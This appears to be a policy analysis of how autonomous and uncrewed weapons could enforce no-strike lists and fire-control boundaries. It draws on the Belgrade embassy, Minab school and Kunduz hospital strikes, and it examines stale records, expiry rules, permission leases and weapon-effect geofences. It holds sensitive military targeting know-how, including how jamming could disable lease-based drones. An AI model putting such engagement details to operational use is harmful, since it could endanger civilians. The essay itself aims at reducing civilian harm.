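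Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* says the purpose of these rules is to decide when safety should come before the mission, and human life before the vehicle. NASA says the system may let an uncrewed aircraft be damaged or destroyed to avoid a piloted one. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* reports that the software resolved conflicts between hazards in linked simulators, which the team used during the Covid-19 lockdowns instead of the further flight tests it had planned. Giving control to one monitor at a time keeps the logic simple enough to check, but if that monitor considers only its own hazard, it could miss a manoeuvre that satisfies two limits.

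Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulation, based on public debate, set the priorities for cars and leave developers to settle the rest. Those remaining choices matter, as in their example of a car that cannot stop and must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming car. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding others, so the car hits the obstacle. This order follows legal liability, which may not always lead to the least harm.

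For armed forces, the law settles part of the order. No ranking may put the mission above the protection of a hospital that is still legally protected. Commanders have to settle most of the rest, and conflicts often cross their areas of authority. For example, the airspace control authority approves a no-fly area, but another headquarters may own the drone that needs to cross it. The joint force commander already resolves disputed airspace requests, and so is the natural choice to rank one component's measures against another's. Arkin and colleagues add that responsibility falls on the people who translate rules into a form that machines can use, as well as on those who write them.

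Before a campaign, commanders could go through the pairs of constraints that might conflict and mark those whose answer depends on the situation. For example, whether a drone's survival should outweigh an area restriction depends on the area's purpose. The contractor's programmers will choose a default for any pair the commanders leave undecided.

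## Boundaries and lists that are wrong at the source

Every rule in a ranking relies on staff records, such as which building is a hospital and which is a barracks. If a record is wrong, a monitor can obey every rule in the right order and still let a weapon hit the hospital. Two American strikes, nearly 27 years apart, hit protected buildings that the targeting databases did not show as protected at those locations. Officials explained the first in public testimony, but the Pentagon has not published its investigation of the second. Both strikes raise the question of whether software that perfectly enforced a no-strike list would have stopped the weapon.

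### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its campaign in Kosovo. American intelligence officers proposed an attack on the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that supported the army. That July, George Tenet, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), explained to a House committee how the attack hit the Chinese embassy instead (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*).

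The officers had the headquarters' street address but needed its coordinates for the strike. One of them looked for the address on three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997. None marked the headquarters, and none showed the Chinese embassy in the right place. The officer estimated the position using intersection and resection, techniques that soldiers learn for locating distant points on land. They give only an approximate position, and Tenet said nobody should use them for aerial targeting. The building the officer chose was the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

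Reviewers then searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other off-limits sites near the coordinates, which is the check a no-strike list exists for. Every database that included the embassy still had its address from before 1996, about four miles away, so the search found no conflict. Satellite images of the building showed no flags or seals. American officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had entered that address in the databases.

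Reviewers at the military's European headquarters and in Washington also compared the coordinates in the target file with those a mapping analyst had entered for the same target, but the two matched because they came from the same mistake. The CIA had held three meetings about the target, and nobody at them asked how the officer had found the building.

One intelligence officer nearly caught the error by chance. The officer remembered that the headquarters was a block away and phoned the task force in Naples on 4 May to say so. On the afternoon of 7 May, the officer learned that the building was on that night's target list and called again, but the aircraft was already on its way. The people in Naples thought the officer meant that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target. China reported that the bombs killed three of its citizens.

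Perfect enforcement would not have helped. If the bomber's software had refused to release a weapon within 400 metres of any listed embassy, it would have measured about 6,400 metres to the building the embassy had left and allowed the release. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, testified that the crew "did exactly what it was told to do", and an uncrewed vehicle following the same instructions would have done the same.

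A correct entry would have stopped the strike, but it would also have stopped a strike on the real headquarters, which was inside the same 400-metre buffer. To attack the headquarters, a commander would have needed a smaller buffer or a way to approve an exception.

Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, called the no-strike system "fundamentally sound" in concept but inadequate, because it depended on databases that staff did not update enough. He also said that this was the only one of about 900 targets that staff had misidentified while developing it. That is a low rate for a 78-day campaign. But the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, and at the same rate about one of them would have been wrong. (A rate based on a single error is only a rough guide, and Hamre's staff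 had not yet explained 14 other cases of unintended damage.)

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during morning lessons. Munitions experts identified fragments consistent with the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. A Tomahawk is in effect a one-way uncrewed aircraft that flies to stored coordinates, so this strike was more like a drone attack than the Belgrade strike was.

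Counts of the dead vary. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security legal analysis from March, gives at least 165. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the site.

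The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, it was fenced off from the base, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. Satellite images showed a sports field and brightly painted walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the Pentagon's target database, still recorded the building as part of the base. US Central Command reportedly created the coordinates from that record without checking it against newer images.

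At least one analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by the Los Angeles Times and summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

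Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) summarises a CNN report based on three unnamed sources. They said the software for developing targets automatically alerted staff that some records were years old and needed to be verified again. Adding such a target to the strike list required a senior officer's approval, and senior commanders gave it anyway to save time. Two of the sources believed this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

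Analysts tried to update thousands of records before the war but ran out of time. They started with mobile targets and sites that threatened American forces and left fixed facilities until later, so the record for the base beside the school was more than ten years old. This order made sense for protecting troops, but it gave the least attention to the records that were easiest to check, because a building stays in place and a satellite can photograph it at any time.

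Nobody has publicly reported that the school had its own entry on a no-strike list. Newser, summarising the news site Semafor, reports that analysts either overlooked the school or never entered it in American databases. If so, enforcing the list perfectly would again have failed to prevent the strike. A rule about the age of the target record might have saved the school. The Pentagon's software already had that rule, but only as a warning that a senior officer could override.

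### What officials have confirmed

Most of this account comes from anonymous sources. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The military has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July, he said it was possible that old intelligence or an error had led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

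Some of the anonymous claims have better support than others. Several news organisations, citing different officials, reported in March that an American missile had hit the school because of outdated data. Satellite images and missile fragments support these reports, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. The claim about bypassed warnings comes from CNN's three sources, and other outlets have mostly repeated it.

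Accounts of AI's role seem to conflict. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further, since the review is unpublished and listed several causes.

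The two accounts are compatible. Staff used Maven, Palantir's software for finding and assembling targets, to do in minutes what had once taken hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated records, and it did not. Palantir, an American company, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. The software probably did not create the error, but some people relied on it to catch such errors. Reviewers in 1999 had similarly assumed that somebody else had confirmed the location.

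The full findings may not appear soon. An independent investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April, but by early July the Pentagon had still not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented, while a US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would hold back the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections. Kalaycı's *Minab'daki Okula Yapılan Saldırı Tarihi Değiştirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report from Minab, still cited only preliminary findings on 4 December.

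### When a missing entry looks like permission

A program that searches a no-strike list finds either a match or no match. It returns "no match" both for an ammunition store that an analyst checked last week and for a building that nobody has ever looked at. Because the program cannot distinguish a site that was cleared from one that was never checked, the list protects only what somebody has entered in the right place.

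Let *c* be the share of protected buildings in an area that the list records correctly, and *r* the chance that the software obeys an entry. If a weapon is aimed at a protected building by mistake, the chance that the list stops it is

*c* × *r*.

With *c* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.99, the list stops 89.1 per cent of such mistakes. Perfect enforcement raises this to 90 per cent. Halving the number of missing entries instead raises it to about 94 per cent. Engineers can work on *r* in a laboratory, but *c* depends on clerical work in many offices over many years.

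That work has tended to get little attention. Tenet told Congress that staff built the databases "to catalog targets not non-targets", and that maintaining them was often the first activity cut when resources were tight. Commanders are likely to notice a missing target record because it leaves an enemy site standing, but a missing no-strike entry usually has no visible effect until someone bombs the building.

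Designers could add a third status, "not checked", and make the software refuse to attack anything that has it, but checking every building could take too long. If a two-kilometre square in a town holds 2,000 buildings and an analyst needs five minutes for each, checking them all takes about 167 hours, roughly a working week for four people. A square with sides ten times longer and the same density would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one analyst. The rule is practical for a small engagement box but not for a province, unless the weapon can attack only targets, such as warships or radars, that do not depend on the status of a building. Planned strikes on known sites need much less work, since staff only have to check the target and its surroundings.

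### Which remedies would have stopped the strikes

The two failures were different enough that a remedy for one might not have prevented the other:

| Remedy | Belgrade | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Block attacks based on old target records | No; the record was only about three weeks old | Probably |
| Re-check old no-strike entries | Perhaps; the embassy had moved three years earlier | No, if the school had no entry |
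| Look at new satellite images | Probably not; the embassy had no visible markings | Probably; the playground was visible |
| Compare the target with public maps | Perhaps; some maps had the new address | Probably; the school was on open maps |
| Let any analyst place a hold on a site | Perhaps; one officer had doubts three days earlier | Perhaps; one analyst had noted the change in 2019 |

### Expiry dates

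An expiry date forces staff to check a record again after a set time. Suppose one in 100 fixed military sites passes to civilian use each year. Of 1,000 target records that are all ten years old, about 96 would be wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). If a one-year expiry date kept every record no more than a year old, with ages evenly spread, about five would be wrong.

The safe default on expiry differs between target records and no-strike entries, as it does between kill boxes and no-fire areas. An expired target record should block the attack until someone verifies the record, while an expired no-strike entry should stay in force and prompt a check.

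An expiry date should run from the date of the evidence, which for a satellite image is the day it was taken. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the Minab building several times, and cites the New York Times for the claim that the images they used were seven years old. If each review had restarted the expiry period, the record could have looked current on the morning of the strike.

The main objection is that expiry already existed in a mild form, as alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed. A hard block would prevent that, but it could ground much of an air campaign on its first day, when commanders most want to hit air defences and missile sites. A compromise, borrowing from the rule for danger-close strikes, would let a commander approve an attack on an expired record, but only for one target at a time, after seeing the date of the latest image, and under their own name. Commanders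 could still abuse this, but they could no longer approve 1,000 such attacks in bulk.

### Checking the target again

Re-verification means looking at the target again before the attack. The officers who planned the Minab strike could have compared the record with a recent photograph. An image from December 2025 showed dozens of children in the schoolyard, according to Harici.

If each check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 fixed targets need 500 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in a ten-hour day. That does not seem excessive for a planned war, although the usual objection to such checks is that staff have no time. But Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had reportedly shrunk from ten people to one, who would have needed 50 such days. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence,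 but also that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. ProPublica's *Top commanders told Hegseth not to cut civilian protection program* reports that the Pentagon is considering restoring part of the civilian-harm programme.

According to The Decoder, American procedure also treats target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, as optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it ordered vetting. A former senior intelligence official said omitting it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

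A second check is also worth little if it relies on the first one's data, as the circular comparison in 1999 did. Hamre suggested that the target file should describe how the analyst found the location, with a higher standard for office buildings in cities than for oil refineries, which are easy to recognise. He thought senior officers would have questioned the Belgrade target if they had known the method. Software could enforce a version of this by refusing coordinates found by methods unsuited to bombing. Analysts would still have to record their method honestly and know which methods are unsuitable, and the officer in 1999 apparently didn't know that his was.

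### Cross-checks with public data

Software can also compare each target with public maps, websites and satellite images, and flag any that look civilian. The school had appeared online for years, so even a simple search might have found it.

The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more open-source information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. Bloomberg's sources and outside experts still worry that wrong data could lead to deadly errors.

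One problem is false alarms. If five of 1,000 targets are actually civilian, and the software catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the military sites, it would raise about 104 flags, of which only four or five would be correct. Analysts who clear 22 false alarms for every correct flag may begin to clear them all without looking. But 104 careful checks are far less work than 1,000, so the software would be useful if staff took its flags seriously.

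Public data can also be wrong or deliberately false. The three maps in the Belgrade case all failed to show the embassy at its new address. Tenet's staff later found other maps that did show it, along with some Yugoslav government maps that did not. A majority vote among such sources could have cleared the strike, so the software should hold a strike if any credible source disagrees. An enemy could exploit this rule by labelling a headquarters as a school on a public map, but the false label would only delay an attack until a person checked it. Public data should never be enough to clear a target, because a missing label does not prove that a site is unprotected.

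Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst uses it to discover that a base has become a school, the old record remains until someone changes it by hand. Until then, a drone that takes its targets directly from the database would still have the school listed as a base.

Staff can also ask the owners of protected sites where the sites are, as Tenet promised to do with other governments, but a government at war may refuse or lie. Even a correct entry does not guarantee protection. For example, American forces bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 although it was on their no-strike list.

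### A hold that any analyst can place

In both cases someone inside the American system had useful information but no way to use it to stop the attack. The analyst in 2019 wrote a note that the people choosing targets never saw, and the officer in 1999 had to find the right person by phone.

A shared database could let any qualified analyst place a hold on a location, which the software would enforce until someone with authority resolved it. The hold would have to attach to the location instead of the target list, because the officer in 1999 learned only on the last afternoon that the building was a target. Doubt would also have to be sufficient grounds for a hold. The officer suspected only that the building was not the headquarters, not that it was an embassy, and this was enough to justify waiting.

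The objection is that analysts would place too many holds, some mistaken, and commanders would learn to dismiss them as they reportedly dismissed the alerts about old data. Requiring a written reason for each dismissal would slow dismissals and leave a record for investigators, who in the Minab case have reportedly had to trace failures that went back years.

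## Correct boundaries that arrive late, are misread or never arrive

The records were wrong in Belgrade and Minab, but the American record was right in Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan. An American gunship still fired on a hospital there for about half an hour. A correct record helps only if it reaches whoever is about to fire and someone compares it with where the weapon is pointing.

### The hospital in Kunduz

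Taliban fighters controlled most of Kunduz by the evening of 28 September 2015. The next day the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) sent the coordinates of its trauma centre to several American and NATO offices. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that his headquarters received them and passed them to the headquarters below it. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the no-strike list gave the centre's correct location.

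*Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (Campbell, 2015) describes the attack on 3 October. An AC-130, a large aircraft that circles a target and fires guns from its side, took off 69 minutes early to help troops in contact with the enemy. The crew left without the usual briefing or the no-strike data, which was not unusual according to the *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of Pentagon training slides about the case. They had a radio frequency, a call sign and approximate coordinates, and expected to receive the rest by data link on the way. Then the satellite data link failed, cutting off video, email and text chat. The troops they had set out to help no longer needed the aircraft, so commanders diverted it to Kunduz. American special forces there were supporting Afghan troops who planned to clear a building that had belonged to the Afghan intelligence service.

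As they arrived, the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them, and they moved to an orbit about eight miles out. The American controller on the ground gave them the building's correct coordinates, but at that distance the aircraft's sensors pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the building. The crew looked nearby for a large building that matched the description they had heard over the radio, and settled on the hospital.

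The crew had several later chances to catch the error. When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the same coordinates led to the right building, but the crew trusted the description instead. They watched the hospital for over an hour and saw people walking about, none of whom appeared to be armed. They asked the controller to confirm the target and were told "affirm", but did not know that the controller could not see the building.

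One minute before firing, the crew radioed their headquarters at Bagram Airfield with the coordinates of their target, which were the hospital's. Headquarters had the hospital's coordinates and access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. Campbell attributed this partly to the lost video and messages, and partly to a belief at headquarters that the troops needed immediate protection.

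The aircraft began firing at 2:08 a.m., and MSF staff began phoning American officials about 11 minutes later. Official accounts differ on whether those calls had any effect. In November 2015 Campbell said that the gunship had already stopped firing when commanders realized the mistake at 2:37. According to the 2016 summary, the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38. MSF maintains that the attack lasted more than an hour, according to Red River Radio (2016). The investigators found at least 30 deaths, and MSF later raised its count to 42.

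### Who was to blame

Campbell attributed the attack to avoidable human error, compounded by process and equipment failures. The people who requested the strike and those who carried it out had not taken appropriate steps to verify the target, and the ground commander lacked the authority to order it in those circumstances. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016) reports that the military disciplined 16 people, including a general. General Joseph Votel, by then head of Central Command, said that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

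MSF did not accept this. In its first response, it called the errors "gross negligence" and said it was shocking that American forces could attack with neither eyes on the target nor access to the no-strike list. It had already asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body under Additional Protocol I, but the American and Afghan governments had not consented when MSF published *Attack on Kunduz Trauma Centre, Afghanistan* in November 2015. After the full American report came out, MSF (2016) asked why nobody had recommended a court martial, and who should have called off a gunship that had lost its essential communications over a crowded city.

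The official explanation relies heavily on the early take-off, which may be too generous to the planners. The Washington Times (2016), citing the investigation report, found that staff could have added the no-strike list to the plan for retaking Kunduz from several sources but never did. Someone then loaded the plan onto the gunship's computers without the list. An operations officer remembered seeing the hospital's coordinates on a piece of paper at least two days before the attack. The hour on the ground that the crew lost by taking off early might have fixed the problem, or they might have received the same incomplete plan.

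### Which check would have caught it

Campbell said one contributing failure was the lack of a single system for vetting proposed targets against the no-strike list. But such a system would not have been enough if it checked only the target the ground force had proposed, which was the intelligence building about 400 metres away. The coordinates for that building were correct, and a search with a buffer of, say, 150 metres around them would have found no conflict.

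The useful check was on the aim point, the place where the guns were actually pointing. The crew's last message contained it. Software with the list on board could have compared it with every entry in well under a second and refused to fire. Unlike in Belgrade and Minab, a hard constraint would probably have worked here. (It would have been less reliable from eight miles out, where the aircraft's own idea of what it was looking at was wrong by hundreds of metres.)

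The aircraft could also have caught the error without any list, by comparing the aim point with the coordinates in the request. A gap of 400 metres is a good reason to ask again. The crew knew about a discrepancy early on, but they had a plausible explanation because the coordinates had led to an empty field. If the machine had only displayed a warning, they could have explained that away too.

The phone calls might have helped more if the officer who took the first one could have placed a hold on the location, the kind of hold that might have stopped the Belgrade strike. According to the training slides, the report needed about 20 minutes to verify. A hold at 2:20 would have ended the attack after 12 minutes instead of about 29. People who want to protect an enemy position could also call, so a hold placed by phone should probably lapse unless an officer confirms it.

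### Preloading the list and its age

CENTCOM (2016) reported that US aircraft systems now came preloaded with key information, including the no-strike database, so that crews no longer had to rely on the link for it. Staff had verified the coordinates of MSF facilities and similar sites in Afghanistan, and MSF's leaders now had details for contacting the command centre directly. More than 9,000 personnel had received extra training on the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance.

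Preloading the no-strike list suits a case like Kunduz, where the entry was already days old, better than that of a clinic that opens while the aircraft is in the air. If the link is lost, the aircraft still has its list but can't receive corrections to it.

Missing updates for a single flight has little effect. If staff add, move or remove 12 entries a day on a theatre list of 5,000, an aircraft that flies for eight hours without a link will miss four changes. A crew with no list lacks all 5,000 entries. Most of the four missed changes will also be far from the aircraft.

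The list starts to age when someone copies it, though, which may be long before take-off. A one-way attack drone may sit in a crate for a month after a technician loads it. At the same rate of change, its list would be missing 360 corrections at launch, and the drone would look no different from one loaded that morning. A force that preloads its lists therefore also needs a rule that blocks arming if the copy is older than, say, 24 hours.

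An intermittent link can still handle much of the updating if the vehicle already has the no-strike list and needs only the changes. At 100 bytes an entry, the full list takes nearly seven minutes to send over a poor link of 10 kilobits a second, while four changes take about a third of a second.

A rule of "no current list, no weapons" would have prevented the AC-130's crew from firing on the hospital, but also from helping the troops whose emergency had brought them into the air early. An exception for immediate protection would quite possibly have allowed the attack, because the headquarters at Bagram believed that it was dealing with exactly such a case. This holds whichever account of the fighting is right. MSF disputes that American troops were directly under fire, while the training slides describe them as fighting to defend their compound. Keeping a list loaded on every aircraft at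 all times avoids most of the dilemma, since an aircraft launched in an emergency then carries a list that is a few hours old.

### How long a change takes to arrive

No-strike entries mostly concern buildings, which stay where they are. Lines drawn around troops go out of date much faster, and a change to one passes through several hands before a vehicle acts on it:

1. **Decision.** A commander learns that troops have moved and decides to move the line. Say this takes 10 minutes from the event.
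2. **Drafting.** Staff write down the new coordinates and times, check them against neighbouring measures and get approval, which takes 20 minutes.
3. **Publication.** The change waits for the next update to the airspace control order.
4. **Processing.** Each headquarters below reads the update, picks out what concerns its own units and converts it into the format that its vehicles use. This takes another 20 minutes.
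5. **Loading.** An operator sends the new boundary to the vehicle, which checks it and replaces the old one, in 5 minutes if the link is up. Otherwise the change waits until the vehicle lands.
6. **Acknowledgement.** The vehicle reports which version it now holds, so that others can rely on it.

The minutes are invented, but the wait for publication can be estimated from a real figure. Fillman and DeFore write that in the opening phase of past large-scale wars, staffs may have issued up to 12 updates a day to the airspace control order. At one update every two hours, the published data would be one hour old on average, before adding any processing time.

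In general, if *T* is the time between updates and *d* is the total of all the other delays, the data on board have an average age of

*T*/2 + *d*,

and a worst age of *T* + *d*. With the invented figures, *d* is 55 minutes, which gives an average of 115 minutes and a worst case of 175.

If a front moves at 2 kilometres an hour, the publication delay alone puts the line about 2 kilometres out of place on average. The other delays raise the average error to 3.8 kilometres and the worst to 5.8. The Third Infantry Division's advance in 2003 averaged about 7 kilometres an hour, and at that speed the average error would be more than 13 kilometres. With one order a day and no amendments, even the slower front would be nearly 26 kilometres from its line on average.

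| Time between updates | Average age on board | Average error at 2 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 h 55 min | 25.8 km |
| 2 hours | 1 h 55 min | 3.8 km |
| 1 hour | 1 h 25 min | 2.8 km |
| 10 minutes | 1 h | 2.0 km |

Issuing updates more often brings diminishing returns. Going from 12 updates a day to 144 removes less than half of the error, because the 55 minutes of staff work and loading remain. A force that already updates every two hours would gain nearly as much by halving *d* as by doubling the number of updates.

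An outdated line is dangerous when friendly troops advance, because it then lies behind them and a drone that attacks freely beyond it may hit its own side. If they retreat, the line is too far forward, and the drone holds back from attacking ground that only the enemy occupies. Planners can reduce the danger to advancing troops by publishing a line that moves forward on a timetable, set to the fastest advance they think possible. If they allow for 3 kilometres an hour and the troops manage 2, the line is about 1.9 kilometres ahead of the troops after 115 minutes, and the enemy gets some shelter in that strip.

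Acknowledgement is easy to neglect because a vehicle can obey a new boundary without sending one, but the staff then don't know which vehicles have the update. If each of 40 vehicles has a 98 per cent chance of loading an update correctly and on time, the chance that all 40 do so is about 45 per cent. At 12 updates a day, the staff should expect nine or ten failures a day across the 40 vehicles.

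Staff can reduce the harm from a missed message by choosing whom to tell first. When they create a no-fire area for troops who are about to move, they should tell everyone who might fire and get their replies before the troops set off. When they cancel one, they should first confirm that the troops have left. Fillman and DeFore want every kill box to appear in the airspace control order or an update to it, because otherwise it is very difficult to ensure that everyone involved knows about it. Their manual still has options for targets that appear too suddenly to wait for an update.

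### Boundaries that one side did not know about

Friendly fire has happened even when the relevant rule was clear to some of the people involved, because it had not reached the others.

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. A standing rule required fighters to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered, so the pilots expected no friendly aircraft there. But Army helicopters had regularly been entering before the sweep. The helicopters were also transmitting the wrong identification code because their crews did not know that a different one applied inside the zone. Controllers in a radar aircraft had been in contact with the helicopters but did not stop the fighters.

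An uncrewed fighter loaded with the published rule would have had the same false expectation. It would also have had the right code and no way to discover that the Army was using a different one. The F-15 pilots had a chance to look at the helicopters but misidentified them as Iraqi. The data the fighters used should have included the exception and the names of the units it covered.

On 23 March 2003, a company of US Marines crossed a canal at the northern edge of Nasiriyah, in southern Iraq. Within about an hour, a controller with another company, which had fallen behind, cleared two Air Force A-10 attack aircraft to strike north of the canal, believing that no Marines were there. The A-10s attacked the Marines who had crossed. Eighteen Marines died in the fighting around the canal that day, and investigators could not establish how many of them the A-10s had killed. The investigators found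 that the controller had not obtained the battalion approval that a standing order required.

The canal made a good boundary because pilots could see it and it did not move, but it was accurate only until the Marines crossed. A drone with permission to attack vehicles north of the canal would have attacked too, and a monitor would have recorded that it stayed in its area. It would have helped if the permission had depended on a fresh report from every company nearby and lapsed when one of them stopped reporting.

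### Two flights that nobody could steer

Sometimes operators know where a boundary is but cannot command the vehicle to stay inside it. On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan as it headed towards the border with Tajikistan. The Air Force sent a crewed F-15E, which hit the Reaper with a missile before it left Afghan airspace. The operators regained the link as the Reaper was going down and flew it into a mountain.

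On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost its link with an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight from Maryland. The aircraft was supposed to turn back by itself, but a software fault prevented that. It flew on for about 23 nautical miles into the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control and brought it back.

Both aircraft had a routine for losing the link, but it did not work, which left only a fighter in one case and a recovered link in the other to keep them from crossing the line. Old data did not cause either failure, as national borders and the airspace around a capital rarely change. A separate monitor of the Safeguard type, with its own copy of the border, would have been a much cheaper backstop than an F-15. It would need the same borders stored on board before every flight, which is easy because they are so stable.

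### What a vehicle should do with old constraints

A vehicle that no longer receives updates can keep obeying every constraint it has stored, let some expire, or stop. This default action determines where it flies, but the vehicle also needs a rule for what it may still attack.

For example, a drone might take off at 14:00 to attack targets in a kill box that is open until 16:00. Jamming cuts its link at 14:40. At 15:00 the commander closes the box because a friendly company has to enter it, but the drone does not receive the order. In the second row, the drone's permission to attack lapses at 14:55, 15 minutes after the last contact.

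| Rule on board | Last moment it may attack | Minutes it may attack in a closed box | Minutes lost if the box had stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything as loaded | 16:00 | 60 | 0 |
| Let permissions lapse, keep prohibitions | 14:55 | 0 | 65 |
| Stop attacking at once | 14:40 | 0 | 80 |

**Keeping everything** makes sense if the commander has chosen an area that will stay valid without supervision, such as a patch of sea with no friendly ships due for hours. The enemy gains nothing by jamming the link. However, the vehicle misses every change made after 14:40. The most important of these are early closures, which commanders usually order because people are about to enter the box.

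**Letting permissions lapse** is a technique from computer science, where a temporary permission to use shared data is called a lease. The headquarters renews the drone's permission to attack every few minutes, and the permission ends if no renewal arrives. A commander who closes the box at 15:00 and cannot reach the drone still knows that it will have stopped attacking by 15:15, and can send the company in then without any acknowledgement.

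The lease also helps protect sites that persistent prohibitions miss. A drone that keeps every old no-fire area still has no record of a clinic that opened at 14:50, but once the lease lapses, the drone no longer has permission to attack.

How long the lease should be depends on who might enter the area. If the nearest friendly troops are *s* kilometres from it, the commander wants a margin of *b* kilometres, and the troops move at *v* kilometres an hour, the lease can last

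*L* = (*s* − *b*)/*v*.

For a company on foot 1.5 kilometres away, moving at 2 kilometres an hour, with a margin of half a kilometre, the lease is half an hour. If the company is in vehicles moving at 20 kilometres an hour, it is three minutes. The formula is of little use for civilians because they don't report their positions, so their lease has to depend on how quickly traffic in the area changes.

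The military drawback is that an enemy can disarm the drone by jamming for longer than the lease lasts. Enemies tend to jam when they attack, so troops who count on the drone would lose its firepower when they need it most. A commander can issue a longer lease for a smaller area, but this increases the risk to anyone who enters that area.

Many prohibitions have an end time, which complicates the rule of keeping them while the link is down. If a no-fire area was due to end at 15:30, the headquarters may have extended it at 15:15 without the drone receiving the change. Keeping the area in force until the link returns is the cautious choice, and the drone loses only some targets. Limits on movement need to expire on schedule instead. If a zone that kept a route clear for ten minutes for a passing helicopter never ended, it could block the drone's way home for the rest of the flight.

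**Stopping at once** is the safest of the three for people on the ground and the easiest to test. But links often drop for harmless reasons, such as a hill or a banked turn. If a drone has to stop attacking and request a new permission after every 20-second interruption, its operator will spend the flight renewing permissions, and an enemy can force the same stop with a short burst of jamming. This option suits a vehicle working close to friendly troops or in a town, where acting on a single stale permission could do the most harm.

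At Kunduz, the AC-130's crew could talk to the controller and to Bagram throughout, and only the data were missing. A drone could similarly have a perfect video link to its operator but have received no constraint updates since noon because a server has stopped passing them on. A timer that restarts with every radio contact would treat that drone as up to date. The timer should run from the last message confirming that a particular version of the constraints is still current. This message needs only a few bytes and can go out every minute. The timer should count elapsed time on the vehicle's own clock, because an enemy could otherwise use a false satellite signal to set the time back and keep an old permission valid.

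## The vehicle's position and the reach of its weapon

A drone with up-to-date boundaries can stay outside a no-fire area for its whole flight and still hit a hospital inside it. A geofence checks the vehicle's position, but a no-fire area bars fires and their effects. To respect a no-fire area, the software has to predict where the weapon will land and how far the damage will spread, then compare that with the boundary. The geofences that NASA and the Guardrails team flew do not make these predictions, because their designers only wanted to contain the aircraft.

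### Where the two tests disagree

Take the no-fire area of 400 metres around a hospital from the earlier example, and a drone whose weapon can fly two kilometres. (Unless a named source gives it, every distance and error figure in this section is an invented round number, and none describes a real weapon.)

A keep-out geofence does not stop a drone from firing into the area from outside it. Engineers can fix that by checking the aim point against the boundary as well as the drone's position.

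A program that tests only the positions of the drone and its aim point would allow a strike on a mortar 120 metres outside the edge of a hospital's no-strike area, because both are outside it. But if the weapon's effects reach 100 metres, any miss of more than 20 metres towards the hospital carries those effects over the edge. This happens about one time in six if the weapon's misses along that line have a standard deviation of 20 metres.

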